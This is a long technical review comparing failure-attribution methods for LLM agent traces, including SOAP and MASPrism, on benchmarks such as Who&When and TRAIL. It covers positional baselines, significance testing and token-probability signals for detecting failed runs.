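3. Apply singular value decomposition, R = UΣVᵀ. The columns of V are perpendicular directions, starting with the one along which the reference vectors have the largest total squared length.
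4. Keep the first 20 directions and choose a block C of neighbouring ones, such as directions 2 to 6.
5. Measure how strongly the step's vector points along those directions, and take the reciprocal.

The last operation uses two formulas:

q(v) = (1 / |C|) Σ (v · V꜀)²

S = 1 / (q(v) + ε)

The sum runs over the directions c in C, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Suppose C contains two directions. A step with projections of 3 and 4 along them has q = 12.5 and S = 0.08, while a step with projections of 1 and 2 has q = 2.5 and S = 0.4.

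SOAP uses the reciprocal because most steps are ordinary even in a failed run. The main directions of R should therefore describe ordinary behaviour, and a step with little projection along them is unusual. The first directions may reflect only the format or writing style that all steps share, so SOAP can skip them.

#### Passing later evidence back

This score has the same weakness as other scores for single steps: a consequence can look worse than its cause. SOAP corrects for this with attention. With wᵢₜ as the normalised attention from a later step t to step i, it calculates

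Bᵢ = Σₜ wᵢₜS(t) / Σₜ wᵢₜ

and adds part of the result to the original score:

S̃(i) = S(i) + γBᵢ

The setting γ lies between 0 and 1. Bᵢ is a weighted average of the scores of the steps that attend to step i, so a step doesn't rank higher merely because many steps follow it. SOAP uses every later step as evidence, without selecting symptoms, searching for keywords or making a second pass over restored text.

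Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues demonstrate this on an algorithm-generated log. The task was to find which command someone clicked in a video from a 2018 blog post. The scores below are multiplied by 1,000.

| Step | What happened | Original score | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | An agent restated the instructions | 12.32 | 19.94 |
| 2 | Another submitted code that failed to handle an empty search result | 17.44 | **30.42** |
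| 3 | Python reported a type error | **21.64** | 21.64 |
| 4 | An agent asked the group to open a link | 15.76 | 28.63 |
| 5 | The same agent repeated its instructions | 21.45 | 21.45 |
| 6 | The run ended without an answer | 4.87 | 4.87 |

Step 2 is the labelled source. In this test γ was 0.6, and each step passed its score only to the earlier step it attended to most. The type error in step 3 attended most to the code in step 2, so step 2 gained 0.6 × 21.64 = 12.98 and moved into first place. Step 4 nearly ranked first because the repeated instructions in step 5 attended most to it.

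A hand-crafted log is a less convincing example. An agent had to compare three carriers' prices for mailing a DVD to Colombia, and the labelled source of the failure was a click on the wrong carrier's website. The click originally scored 2.59, second to the final step's 2.65. Rescoring raised the click to 2.74 and left the final step unchanged. Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues attribute the increase to attention from later steps, where the agent was stuck on the carrier's form.

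But many other steps in that log gained a similar amount. The source ranked first because it was already close to the top and the last step could not gain anything, since no steps follow it. Adding a fixed bonus of 0.15 to every step except the last would have produced the same answer. A smaller fixed bonus would have done the same in another of the paper's four cases.

### How well SOAP works

The tests covered both parts of Who&When, the CORRECT-ERROR benchmark and two parts of TraceElephant, a benchmark of failed runs by the agent systems Captain-Agent and Magentic-One. The table shows the share of traces in which the top-ranked step was the labelled source of the failure. All columns except the fourth use Qwen3.5-9B. "Best judge" is the most accurate of six prompted methods on each set.

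| Traces | SOAP without rescoring | SOAP | SOAP with DeepSeek-8B | Best judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When, algorithm-generated | 39.15% | 47.62% | 45.50% | 39.68% |
| Who&When, hand-crafted | 33.33% | 34.48% | 28.74% | 21.84% |
| CORRECT-ERROR | 61.38% | 61.78% | 64.68% | 59.92% |
| TraceElephant, Captain-Agent | 33.33% | 35.66% | 42.64% | 23.26% |
| TraceElephant, Magentic-One | 21.01% | 23.19% | 30.43% | 20.29% |

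SOAP did better than the judges on all five sets when all used the same model, but its lead may not hold against judges that use stronger models. ErrorProbe, a judge that uses several prompts to analyse and check a diagnosis, scored 49.21% on the algorithm-generated logs with GPT-5.

The results are more useful as a shortlist than as a single guess. With Qwen3.5-9B, the source of the failure was among SOAP's top five steps in 91.01% of algorithm-generated logs and 50.57% of hand-crafted ones. MASPrism's preliminary attention ranking had higher hit rates, but it covered only logs that fit in memory, so the two methods' figures aren't directly comparable.

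#### The effect of attention

Most of the gain from rescoring comes from the algorithm-generated logs. Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues averaged their results over three random splits of the data. Across the three test sets combined, rescoring added 16 correct answers out of 189 on the algorithm-generated logs, one out of 87 on the hand-crafted logs, three out of 129 on Captain-Agent and three out of 138 on Magentic-One.

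On CORRECT-ERROR, attention raised accuracy only from 61.38% to 61.78%. A simple penalty for later steps, which uses no attention, reached 61.62%, and the 0.16-point difference is much smaller than the variation between the three divisions. On the algorithm-generated logs, the same penalty reached 40.74%, well below the 47.62% with attention.

Another comparison shows the risk of summing scores instead of averaging them. When SOAP gave each step the sum of all later scores, without attention weights, accuracy on the algorithm-generated logs fell from 39.15% to 16.93%. Jin and colleagues report that always naming the first step is 16.13% accurate, so the sum may have favoured the beginning of the log in nearly every case. MASPrism also sums over symptoms, though it weights them by attention.

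The best value of γ varied widely. On the algorithm-generated logs, it was 0.6 for Qwen3.5-9B and 1.0 for DeepSeek-8B. On most other sets, it was 0.1 or 0.2. For DeepSeek-8B on the hand-crafted logs, the selected value was 0, which turns rescoring off.

No group of attention layers was consistently best either. On the algorithm-generated logs, Qwen3.5-9B did best with the earliest quarter of its usable layers, although every quarter improved on the original score. DeepSeek-8B consistently did best with the last quarter. MASPrism's choice of the last 20% might therefore suit only some reader models.

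#### What the hidden-state score measures

A hidden-state score might just reflect how long a step is or how large its vector is. Choosing the longest step was right in 19.05% of algorithm-generated logs, about half of SOAP's accuracy without rescoring, so length alone doesn't explain SOAP's accuracy there. Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues tested the effect of vector size by scaling every vector to norm 1 and choosing the directions again. Accuracy without rescoring fell from 39.15% to 35.45% on the algorithm-generated logs and from 33.33% to 22.99% on the hand-crafted ones.

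Vector size therefore supplies a substantial part of the signal on the hand-crafted logs, where choosing the step with the smallest vector by itself identified 26.44% of the sources. For Magentic-One, by contrast, scaling the vectors raised accuracy slightly, from 21.01% to 23.19%.

Much of SOAP's accuracy doesn't depend on the contents of the reference collection. When random directions replaced those calculated from failed traces, SOAP with rescoring still found 33.33% of the sources in algorithm-generated logs and 25.29% in hand-crafted ones. Random directions contain no information about how agents behave, and projecting onto them gives a rough measure of vector size. Using the reference traces raised accuracy to 47.62% and 34.48%.

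### What SOAP needs

SOAP needs a collection of earlier traces, but it can be small. Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues used 30% of each dataset as the reference. Accuracy was 47.62% with the full reference and 43.39% with only twelve algorithm-generated logs. Using new GPT-4o runs as the reference gave 46.56%, even though they included both successes and failures.

SOAP also needs some labelled traces to choose its settings, despite the paper's subtitle, *Agentic Failure Attribution Without Step-Level Labels*. It uses another 20% of each dataset for this, about 25 algorithm-generated logs and 12 hand-crafted ones. With these logs, it chooses among 210 possible blocks of neighbouring directions for each layer of hidden states, and then among 168 combinations of attention layers, γ and the number of earlier steps that receive each score.

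The labelled traces were separate from the test traces, so this search doesn't directly inflate the reported accuracy, but it makes SOAP harder to use on a new agent. A poor choice can be worse than no rescoring. On Magentic-One, passing each score to only one earlier step reduced accuracy from 21.01% to 15.94%.

A developer could instead use the labelled traces to train a simple classifier on the hidden states. With Qwen3.5-9B, logistic regression reached 43.92% on the algorithm-generated logs, fairly close to SOAP. It reached only 20.69% on the hand-crafted logs, probably because a dozen labelled sources are too few to learn from.

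#### The cost of separate inputs

Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues report that SOAP takes 0.38 s per algorithm-generated log and 0.76 s per hand-crafted log on an Nvidia H200 GPU. SOAP calculates the reference directions only once, in less than 0.3 s. ErrorProbe takes about 6 s per log with the same model. Binary Search, a judge that narrows down the source by repeatedly choosing one half of the log, takes only 0.2 to 0.4 s.

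SOAP's times cover one forward pass per trace, but the paper describes a separate input for each step. One pass is enough for a trace within the 8,192-token limit. For a longer trace, SOAP drops the oldest steps. After that, the inputs no longer begin with the same text, so the model has to process them separately.

If every step of an average hand-crafted log needed a separate pass of 0.76 s, scoring the log would take about 40 s, longer than any judge in the comparison took. The actual time should be lower because the early inputs are short and can share a pass. A developer could avoid most of the extra work by moving the 8,192-token window forward several steps at a time and scoring all the new steps in each pass, although some steps would then have less earlier context.

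## Testing whether the ranking beats simple guesses

Liu and colleagues report that MASPrism outperformed the methods they compared it with on three of four test sets. On one of those three, it led by four traces, and the score used on the other two favors long lists of suspects. A rule that names a step without reading the trace also gets some answers right, so a fair test has to measure how much a method improves on such a rule.

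### Correct first choices on Who&When

The main competitors on Who&When were A2P (a prompted judge) and AgenTracer (a trained tracer based on Qwen3-8B). None of the methods saw the correct answer to the user's task. The table gives the share of logs in which a method's first choice was the labelled source, with the number of logs in brackets.

| Method | Model | Hand-crafted (58 logs) | Algorithm-generated (126 logs) |
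|---|---|---|---|
| MASPrism | Qwen3-0.6B | 27.59% (16) | 36.51% (46) |
| A2P | GLM-5.1 | 20.68% (12) | 43.65% (55) |
| AgenTracer | Qwen3-8B, trained | 20.68% (12) | 37.30% (47) |

Liu and colleagues report a 33.41% improvement over the best competitor on the hand-crafted logs, which is a difference of four logs out of 58. If those logs are a random sample of similar failures, the 95% intervals for accuracy are about 18% to 40% for MASPrism and about 12% to 33% for A2P. Comparing the methods log by log can be more sensitive, but it wouldn't show a significant difference here. Even if MASPrism had found all 12 of the sources A2P found and four more, an exact sign test on those four logs would give a p-value of 0.125.

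A2P found nine more sources than MASPrism on the algorithm-generated logs. Liu and colleagues don't report how often only one of the two methods was right, which is needed to tell whether that lead is significant. MASPrism and AgenTracer differ by one log.

The comparison also includes three judges based on GPT-4o, a model from 2024. The best scored 8.77% on the hand-crafted logs and 16.59% on the algorithm-generated ones. These figures seem to depend a lot on the prompt. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, got 17.2% and 30.2% with the same model, so part of MASPrism's large lead over GPT-4o is due to weak prompts in the comparison.

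#### Other reader models

Liu and colleagues repeated the tests with three larger reader models. The Who&When columns show how many first choices were correct, and the TRAIL columns show location accuracy.

| Reader model | Hand-crafted | Algorithm-generated | GAIA | SWE-bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 16 | 44 | 0.591 | 0.451 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 13 | 42 | 0.621 | 0.482 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 11 | 47 | 0.660 | 0.489 |
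| Llama-3.2-3B | 12 | 50 | 0.643 | 0.512 |

MASPrism's lead on the hand-crafted logs depends on the smallest model. With the other three, it found 11 to 13 of the 58 sources, about as many as A2P and AgenTracer. The average over all four models is 13, or 22%. The differences between models are small enough to be due to chance, so they don't show that small models are better at this task.

The table lists 44 correct algorithm-generated logs for Qwen3-0.6B, but the headline accuracy of 36.51% corresponds to 46. Liu and colleagues say that repeated runs under the same configuration never changed the rankings, so random variation probably doesn't explain the difference. The two counts may come from different versions of the program. The discrepancy makes little difference to the conclusion, but it shows why a gap of one or two logs between methods means very little.

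### What the TRAIL score rewards

On TRAIL, Liu and colleagues report location accuracy, which is actually recall, the share of labelled error locations that a method finds. A location counts as found only if the method names exactly the right span. Wrong guesses don't lower the score, so a method that submitted every span would score 1.

MASPrism scored 0.591 on GAIA and 0.451 on SWE-bench. The best judge that could process both sets, Gemini-2.5-Pro, scored 0.546 and 0.238. OpenAI's o3 scored 0.535 on GAIA, but the SWE-bench traces were too long for it. Deshpande and colleagues report a headline score of 11% for Gemini-2.5-Pro on TRAIL. This is far below its two location scores above, which don't require naming the right type of error.

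MASPrism submits up to ten locations per trace, and traces average about 31 spans on GAIA and 34 on SWE-bench. Ten random picks would score about 0.33 on GAIA and 0.30 on SWE-bench. The true chance level is somewhat higher, because ten picks cover a larger share of a short trace. MASPrism therefore finds less than twice as many errors as random picking on GAIA, and about one and a half times as many on SWE-bench.

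Naagarajan and Streif's own count averages 31.2 steps per GAIA trace and 34.2 per SWE-bench trace, which supports Liu and colleagues' span counts over Deshpande and colleagues' much lower GAIA figure.

Gemini-2.5-Pro scored 0.238 on SWE-bench, lower than ten random picks would, but its answers weren't necessarily worse than random. Suppose a trace has 33 spans and five of them contain errors. A judge that names two spans and is right both times scores 0.40. Ten random picks score 0.30 on average, with one or two of the ten right. A developer would much prefer the judge's two-span list to a ten-span list that scored 0.45.

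Liu and colleagues don't report how many locations the judges named, so a higher score in their comparison could come from better diagnosis or from a longer list. Precision, the share of submitted locations that are right, would help tell these apart. Naagarajan and Streif count an average of 4.01 spans with errors per TRAIL trace. At that rate, MASPrism's GAIA score means about 2.4 of its ten suggestions are right, compared with 1.3 for random picks.

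On SWE-bench, picking the first ten spans might be a stronger baseline than picking spans at random. Naagarajan and Streif used one labelled span per trace, and in this part of TRAIL that span was on average about a quarter of the way through. The first ten spans cover almost 30% of an average trace, so they would probably include many of the errors. MASPrism's formula also favours early steps, and Liu and colleagues did not test how much this contributes to its score.

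Liu and colleagues chose different symptom shares for Who&When and TRAIL based on how people had labelled the test data, which is another reason for caution. They do not report using a separate set of traces to choose these values, and they give no results with the same value for both benchmarks.

### Rules that don't read the trace

The steps labelled as the source of a failure often cluster at certain places in a trace. In three sets of failures from the customer-service agents that Naagarajan and Streif tested, always naming the last step was right 67% to 96% of the time. In other collections, the errors come early. Bansal and Balaji (2026), in *OpenDiscoveryTrace*, found that 68.1% of first errors by agents doing scientific tasks were in the first step, although half the traces from their main models had no more than two steps.

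A method can exploit such a pattern without anyone intending it. *Error Trace Regression*, for example, calculates the probability of failure from a step's index and how unusual the step looks compared with healthy runs. It reports a sensitivity of 0.81 for root-cause steps, against 0.47 for methods based on log-probability. Testing a version with only the index would show how much the unusualness score contributes.

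Naagarajan and Streif propose a correction that needs only the position of the labelled step in each trace.

1. Score three positional baselines, which always name the first, middle or last step. Also calculate the accuracy of a random guess, which is the average of 1/n over all traces, where n is the number of steps.
2. Choose the best of the three positional rules on a random half of the traces and score it on the other half. Repeat this with many random splits and average the results.
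3. Subtract the best rule's accuracy from the method's accuracy. Report the difference with a confidence interval and a paired significance test.
4. When testing several methods or datasets, correct the p-values for the number of tests.

The difference in the third operation is the method's positional lift:

L = accuracy of the method − accuracy of the best positional rule

The split in the second operation prevents a small bias. The rule that scores best of the three on a given set of traces does so partly by luck, so choosing and scoring it on the same traces makes it look better than it is. Across the benchmarks in the audit, this bias averaged less than one percentage point, which suggests that a developer with a few dozen traces can start with the simpler calculation, without the split.

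The interval comes from bootstrapping. A program draws traces at random with replacement until it has a new set of the original size, recalculates L, and repeats this many times. The middle 95% of the results form the interval. If the interval includes zero, there isn't clear evidence that the method does better than the rule.

#### Lift on Who&When

On the hand-crafted logs, the last-step rule finds 7 of 58 sources, or 12.1%. On the algorithm-generated logs, the first-step rule finds 20 of 126, or 15.9%. Zhang and colleagues, who built the benchmark, reported that all their judges beat random guessing and concluded that language models are needed for the task. But their best result on the hand-crafted logs was 8.6%, lower than the last-step rule's 12.1%.

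Naagarajan and Streif also calculated the lift, in percentage points, of several published systems from their reported accuracies. The table includes RAFFLES and CHIEF, both published in 2026.

| System | Logs | Accuracy | Lift | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CHIEF | Hand-crafted | 29.3% | +17.2 | +2 to +31 |
| RAFFLES | Hand-crafted | 27.6% | +15.5 | +2 to +29 |
| AgenTracer | Hand-crafted | 20.7% | +8.6 | −5 to +21 |
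| Best original judge | Hand-crafted | 8.6% | −3.4 | −14 to +7 |
| RAFFLES | Algorithm-generated | 51.6% | +35.7 | +25 to +46 |
| AgenTracer | Algorithm-generated | 37.3% | +21.4 | +11 to +32 |
| Best original judge | Algorithm-generated | 25.4% | +9.5 | −1 to +19 |

The audit does not include MASPrism, but the same calculation applies to its published results. MASPrism found the source in 16 hand-crafted logs, the same number as RAFFLES, so its lift is also 15.5 points, with an interval of about 2 to 29. On the algorithm-generated logs it found one source fewer than AgenTracer, for a lift of 20.6 points. MASPrism does better than the three positional rules on both parts, though its interval on the hand-crafted logs only just excludes zero.

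This conclusion depends on which MASPrism result is right. When Jin and colleagues reran the method, it found three sources in the hand-crafted logs, while the last-step rule finds seven. On the algorithm-generated logs, its accuracy in their rerun was 33.87%, still about twice that of the first-step rule.

Stronger rules reduce the lift further. Naagarajan and Streif also tested a rule that always names the same step number, which they chose on half the logs and scored on the other half. In the algorithm-generated logs, the best choice was the second step, which was right 26.0% of the time, 10.5 points below MASPrism. In the hand-crafted logs, the best choice was the ninth step, which was right 13.4% of the time, 14.2 points below MASPrism. Treating the method and the rule as independent, rough 95% intervals for these lifts are about −1 to +22 points and 0 to +29 points, so neither lift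 is clearly above zero.

Simple rules can also use patterns other than position. Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues' longest-step rule scored 19.54% on hand-crafted test logs, higher than any of these positional rules. Naagarajan and Streif tested another simple method, which looks for error and retry words, repeated text and drift from the task. It found 10 of the 58 hand-crafted sources, as many as their GPT-4o judge, but did worse than the first-step rule on the algorithm-generated logs.

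None of the methods that Naagarajan and Streif ran themselves had a significant lift on agent traces after correction for multiple tests. But their procedure can detect skill. Two judges that looked for the first wrong step in mathematical solutions beat the positional rules on all four sets, and six of the eight differences remained significant after correction. SOAP would also have a positive lift on both parts of Who&When, but its developers tuned it on labelled logs from the same benchmark.

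#### Lift on TRAIL

Positional rules are weak on TRAIL. Guessing the middle step was right in about 10% of GAIA traces and 3% of SWE-bench traces, but Naagarajan and Streif's GPT-4o judge did worse. Across 143 traces, the judge never picked the labelled step and came within two steps of it in 18%.

That result is so poor that it may reflect a problem with the test. Given the lengths of the traces, random guesses would be exactly right about seven times in 143, and would have less than a one in a thousand chance of never being right. The judge may have numbered the steps differently from the labels or avoided the kind of span that people tended to label. So we can't yet conclude from this test that judges are unable to find errors in TRAIL.

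The test also counts only one span in each trace as correct, although 81.1% of the traces have errors in more than one span. A judge that found a different labelled error would be marked wrong. The scores therefore aren't comparable with MASPrism's location accuracy, which gives credit for every labelled error.

### Checking the decisive step by replay

Naagarajan and Streif's customer-service failures come from τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench. A run succeeds if the shop's or airline's database ends in the right state, and the benchmark supplies a list of correct actions that lead to it. A program can therefore check whether a particular step ruined a run.

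The program restores the database to its state after each step of a failed run, then tries to finish the task with the correct actions. If this works after step 6 but not after step 7, step 7 made success impossible and is the decisive step. For example, the agent might have cancelled the wrong booking at step 7. If the task can still be finished after the last step, no single action made success impossible, and the agent stopped too early.

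Replay could verify a decisive step in only 66 of 596 failures (11.1%). For the others, Naagarajan and Streif label the point where the agent gave up, which is by definition at or near the end of the run. This is why the last-step rule did so well. On 38 failures with a verified step, the best positional rule was right 44.2% of the time, compared with 42.5% for random guesses, which do well because these runs are very short.

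The share of failures with a verified step varied greatly between tasks and agents.

| Benchmark | Share with a verified step | Failed runs | Agent's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench, telecom | 87.4% | 199 | GPT-4.1 |
| τ²-bench, retail | 63.3% | 60 | GPT-4.1 |
| τ-bench, airline | 36.4% | 154 | Llama-3.1-8B |
| SWE-bench Verified | 7.6% | 198 | CoderForge-32B |
| τ-bench, retail | 2.3% | 442 | Llama-3.1-8B |

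The share of runs counted as unrecoverable also depends on the test. For SWE-bench Verified, Naagarajan and Streif applied the known repair to the agent's code after each step and checked whether the software then passed its tests. By that measure, 7.6% of runs became unrecoverable. The share rises to 52.4% if the criterion is only whether the repair can still be applied.

Most failures may still have a source despite these figures. Replay identifies a step that made success impossible, whereas Zhang and colleagues define the source as the earliest mistake whose correction would have led to success. In the example run about the bridge, step 2 is the source by their definition, but replay would find no decisive step because an agent could still look up the right year at any time. A developer who wants to know where the agent went wrong needs Zhang and colleagues' definition, even though it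 is harder to check.

Judges can lose accuracy because of such differences. In the airline runs, GPT-4o tended to name an early mistake, while the labels marked the point where the agent gave up. Naagarajan and Streif tested the effect of the definition with another judge, Mistral-Small-24B. When they told it how runs that end too early are labeled, its accuracy rose from 41% to 85% on one set of airline failures and from 5% to 31% on another, but it still did worse than the last-step rule on both.

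### How far people agree on the source

Many researchers doubt that a failed run has one correct answer. Liu and colleagues use Who&When's single labels but cite work suggesting that several steps can be informative when agents depend on one another. Naagarajan and Streif cite researchers who call a single labelled step ill-posed. So when a method returns a ranked list, some of its apparent misses may be reasonable diagnoses.

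Careful selection can make the labels more reliable. Wang, Xie and Huo (*TrajAudit*, 2026) built the RootSE benchmark from failed runs of coding agents. They started with 500 traces. Removing those with ambiguous tasks left 412, and removing those whose tests checked requirements that the task didn't mention left 364. They then kept only the 102 traces with exactly one failing test, because several failing tests might have separate causes.

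Two annotators labelled these traces independently. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.78, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The traces average about 50 steps, so two people would seldom choose the same step by accident. The kappa therefore suggests that the annotators initially chose different steps in roughly a fifth of the traces, even after the strict selection. They discussed these cases and brought in a third expert for those they couldn't resolve.

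Wang and colleagues then tested 30 randomly chosen labels by replacing the labelled step with a corrected one, leaving everything before it unchanged, and letting the agent continue. All 30 runs succeeded. This is good evidence that the labelled steps mattered, but correcting a later step might also have worked. They also don't report how often the agent succeeded when it continued from the same point without a correction, so some of the runs might have succeeded anyway.

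These labels are probably better than most, but RootSE excludes many failures that involve unclear requirements or several faults at once, and real failures often do. A method could therefore do well on RootSE and still have trouble with the failures that developers find hardest to diagnose.

### Larger benchmarks and planted errors

Who&When's 58 hand-crafted logs are too few to distinguish methods whose accuracy differs by a few percentage points. *RecordRoute* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2026) used 6,257 failure traces from the much larger Who&When Pro. The traces come from eight agent frameworks and 16 sets of tasks, and average only about six steps. If each framework counts equally, random guesses are right 31% of the time, the first-step rule 35% and the last-step rule 29%. If each trace counts equally, the last-step rule is right almost half the time, so position alone can still produce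 a high score.

The errors in Who&When Pro are planted, so the source of each failure is known without a person having to judge it. But planting an error can leave traces in the wording that a natural mistake would not leave. RecordRoute represents each step by its words and short character sequences, and learns from labelled failures which step to rank first. It found 90.86% of the planted errors. When Duan and colleagues hid the content words and the user's task, it still found 86.75%, so it may be recognising how the planted text was written.

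RecordRoute was much less accurate on natural failures, even after training on examples from the same benchmark. It found the source in 27.06% of 218 failures in TraceElephant, where traces average 27 steps and random guesses are right 8.72% of the time. The longer traces explain part of the drop. On 126 natural failures from Who&When, it was right 37.46% of the time, about the same as MASPrism's 36.51% on what appear to be the same algorithm-generated logs. RecordRoute uses no language model, but it needs labelled failures for training.

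The results on those 126 logs also show why a shortlist needs its own baseline. RecordRoute's top three steps included the source in 77.78% of logs. The first three steps of the log included it in 51.59%. A standard keyword search for words from the user's task had it in its top three in 65.87%, although it ranked the source first in only 12.70%. A method with a top-3 hit rate of 65% would therefore be no improvement on a keyword search here.

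High accuracy on one agent framework may not carry over to another. Duan and colleagues trained RecordRoute on seven of the eight frameworks in Who&When Pro and tested it on the eighth, repeating this for each framework. Its accuracy over all traces fell to 49.03%, slightly below the last-step rule's 49.38%. MASPrism needs no training, so it may work better on a new framework, but its symptom share and choice of layers could still suit some kinds of trace better than others.

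### A test on one's own traces

A developer can test a ranking method on failures from the agent they plan to use it on. A useful test takes more labelling than computation.

1. **Define the answer before labelling.** Decide whether the target is the earliest mistake, any mistake that mattered, or the step that made success impossible. Have two people label each trace separately, without seeing the method's ranking. Let them mark several acceptable steps or none, and record how often they disagree.

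2. **Separate the traces used for tuning.** Choose the reader model, the symptom share and the layers on one set of failures, and use another for the final score. Keep all runs of the same task in the same set, because they often fail in similar ways.

3. **Fix the length of the list.** If a developer will look at three steps, measure the top-3 hit rate and give every method three choices. If traces have several labelled errors, report precision as well as recall. The expected recall of k random picks in a trace of n steps is k/n, or 1 if the trace has fewer than k steps.

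4. **Score the cheap rules.** Include the first, middle and last steps, the best fixed step number, the longest step and a random guess. For a shortlist, use the first k, last k and longest k steps. Add a search for the first step containing "error" or "exception", and the step just before it. Choose the best rule on the tuning set.

5. **Include a judge that gives only a step number.** Run it on the same reader model with the same shortened trace, so that the comparison shows whether NLL and attention add anything to an ordinary prompt.

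6. **Compare the methods trace by trace.** Suppose there are 100 traces. The method and the best rule are both right on 5, only the method is right on 23, only the rule is right on 9, and both are wrong on 63. The method's accuracy is 28% and the rule's is 14%, so the lift is 14 points, with a 95% interval of about 3 to 25. A sign test on the 32 traces where only one was right gives a p-value of 0.02. If several methods are in the test, correct for the number of comparisons.

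7. **Correct the suggested steps and rerun the agent.** Take 20 or 30 failures, replace the highest-ranked step with a corrected version and let the agent continue several times. Do the same without the correction, and with a correction to the step that the best cheap rule names. A suggestion is useful if correcting it leads to success more often than the alternatives do.

The number of traces to label depends on how large an improvement would matter. If a method is right 30% of the time and the best rule 15%, a test needs about 120 traces for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. This assumes that whether the method is right on a trace is independent of whether the rule is. Under the same assumption, detecting a gap as small as the one between MASPrism and A2P on the hand-crafted logs in Who&When would take about 600 traces, ten times as many as that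 part of the dataset contains.

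## Using the signals on runs not known to have failed

An agent in daily use may complete thousands of runs, and its developer often doesn't know which of them failed. NLL and attention might identify the failures with little compute, but MASPrism was tested only on traces of failed runs. Liu and colleagues suggest combining the step scores into one suspicion score for the whole trace. They leave it to future work to calibrate that score and measure its false positives on a mix of successful and failed runs.

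### A ranking always names a suspect

MASPrism compares the steps of one trace with each other. With its Who&When setting, it treats the 20% of steps with the highest NLL as symptoms, however low those values are. It therefore finds symptoms in successful runs too, and returns a ranked list of suspects. Some of these symptoms may be real errors, because an agent can call a tool with a wrong argument, read the error message, correct the call and finish the task.

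Comparing scores across traces doesn't solve this, because scores grow with the number of steps. In the earlier example of a 50-step trace with equal NLL and evenly spread attention, step 1 scored 40. In a 10-step trace with two symptoms, step 1 would score only 2 × 1.6 = 3.2, although neither trace contains any sign of trouble.

A score that grows with length might still appear to detect failure, because failed runs are often longer than successful ones. A fair test therefore needs the number of steps as a baseline, just as a test of attribution needs positional baselines.

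Studies of failure detection usually report AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the probability that a randomly chosen failed run scores higher than a randomly chosen successful one. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance level, and an AUROC of 1 means every failed run scores higher than every successful one.

### Token probabilities in wrong answers

The most direct evidence on NLL comes from mathematics problems. In *Trajectory-Triggered Sparse Collaborative Decoding*, Trivedi, Surineni and colleagues (2026) had a small model write most of each solution and a larger model add short corrections. To decide when to call the larger model, they tried to use the small model's token probabilities to predict whether its final answer would be wrong.

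Qwen2.5-1.5B, one of the small models tested, got 26% of the problems wrong on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. In separating wrong answers from right ones, the NLL of a single token had an AUROC of 0.528 and the entropy of the next-token probabilities had 0.531, where 0.5 is chance. Their rate of change over a few tokens was no more informative. A model can assign high probability to its tokens while following a wrong approach, or low probability to a word and still reach the right answer.

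Features of the whole probability curve did much better. Trivedi and colleagues calculated the mean, minimum, maximum, 10th and 90th percentiles, standard deviation and slope of 12 series of values, including NLL, entropy and the margin between the two most likely tokens. Adding solution length gave 85 features. The best single feature reached an AUROC of 0.803, and a logistic regression on all 85 reached 0.864. In wrong solutions, the margin tended to shrink and was less stable.

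The better result also used NLL, and high NLL percentiles were among its strongest features. The weak signal was NLL at a single token. MASPrism averages NLL over a step, which is longer than a token but much shorter than a whole solution, so neither figure applies to it directly.

Length, one of the 85 features, may also explain some of the 0.864, but Trivedi and colleagues don't report how well it predicts wrong answers by itself. The regression needed about 400 solutions labelled right or wrong. Trivedi and colleagues warn that their results may not carry over to tool use.

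#### How much of the solution to read

Thoria, Jafari and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Fail*, tested whether the beginning of a solution predicts failure better than the whole. They collected one solution per problem from models working on mathematics, science and programming. They calculated the mean and maximum of five uncertainty measures over the first 128 tokens, several longer openings up to 2,048 tokens, and the complete solution. They then used logistic regression on the ten features from each span to predict whether the answer was wrong.

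They distinguish two patterns. In a committed failure, the model settles on a wrong approach early, and later tokens only dilute the evidence. In persistent uncertainty, evidence accumulates until the end, so the complete solution is the best predictor. They classified 14 of 23 combinations of model and problem set, some split by difficulty, as committed and the other nine as persistent.

Thoria and colleagues report that the results matched their predictions in 20 of the 23 cases. However, the 14 committed cases were certain to match, because a case counted as committed only if an opening did better than the complete solution. They also chose the best opening and measured its advantage on the same data, which tends to exaggerate the advantage.

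Even so, the average advantage in PR-AUC in the committed cases was only 0.013, with a 95% interval of 0.005 to 0.020. PR-AUC summarises what share of flagged answers are wrong as the threshold varies. A random ranking has a PR-AUC equal to the share of all answers that are wrong.

The overall level of accuracy matters more to someone with a finished trace. Gemma4-31B got 43 of 198 graduate-level science questions wrong, so a random ranking would score about 0.22. Rankings based on the complete solutions scored 0.40, and those based on only the first 512 tokens scored 0.45. Both scores are about twice the chance level but still leave many false alarms.

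Disagreement between repeated solutions was a much stronger signal. In tests of three models on the same science questions, agreement among 15 solutions had a PR-AUC of about 0.78, compared with about 0.42 for uncertainty within one solution. Using both signals raised the PR-AUC by 0.026 to 0.045, but the interval for each model's gain included zero. Repeating an agent's run 15 times would usually take far more compute than reading its trace once.

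#### Sparse evidence in agent runs

Agent runs may be harder than mathematics problems because most of a long run has little to do with its failure. In *When Evidence is Sparse*, Baidya, Liang and colleagues (2026) had three language models rate the turns of failed runs from five collections of dialogues and agent tasks. Only 5% to 11% of turns were rated highly relevant to the failure. On average, the first such turn came 59% to 84% of the way through the run.

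Averaging NLL over a whole run would dilute such sparse evidence, as averaging over a long step does. Using the highest score instead would tend to rank long runs higher because they contain more scores.

The raters may also have favoured symptoms over sources, because they saw completed failures. That would explain why the relevant turns come so late. This bias matters less for detection than for attribution, since a visible symptom is enough to make a run worth checking.

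### What a prefill pass can recompute

Trivedi et al. and Thoria et al. used probabilities that the models produced while generating text. If only the finished text was saved, a prefill pass can recover most of these signals, because the same model given the same preceding text produces the same next-token probabilities, apart from rounding.

| Signal | What a developer needs to compute it from a finished trace |
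|---|---|
| NLL of the tokens in the trace | A prefill pass with an open-weight model |
| Entropy, margin and similar measures | The same pass, with the probabilities of other possible tokens |
| Hidden states | The same pass, with access to the chosen layer |
| Agreement between several answers | New answers, so a prefill pass isn't enough |
| Number of steps and length of the text | No model |

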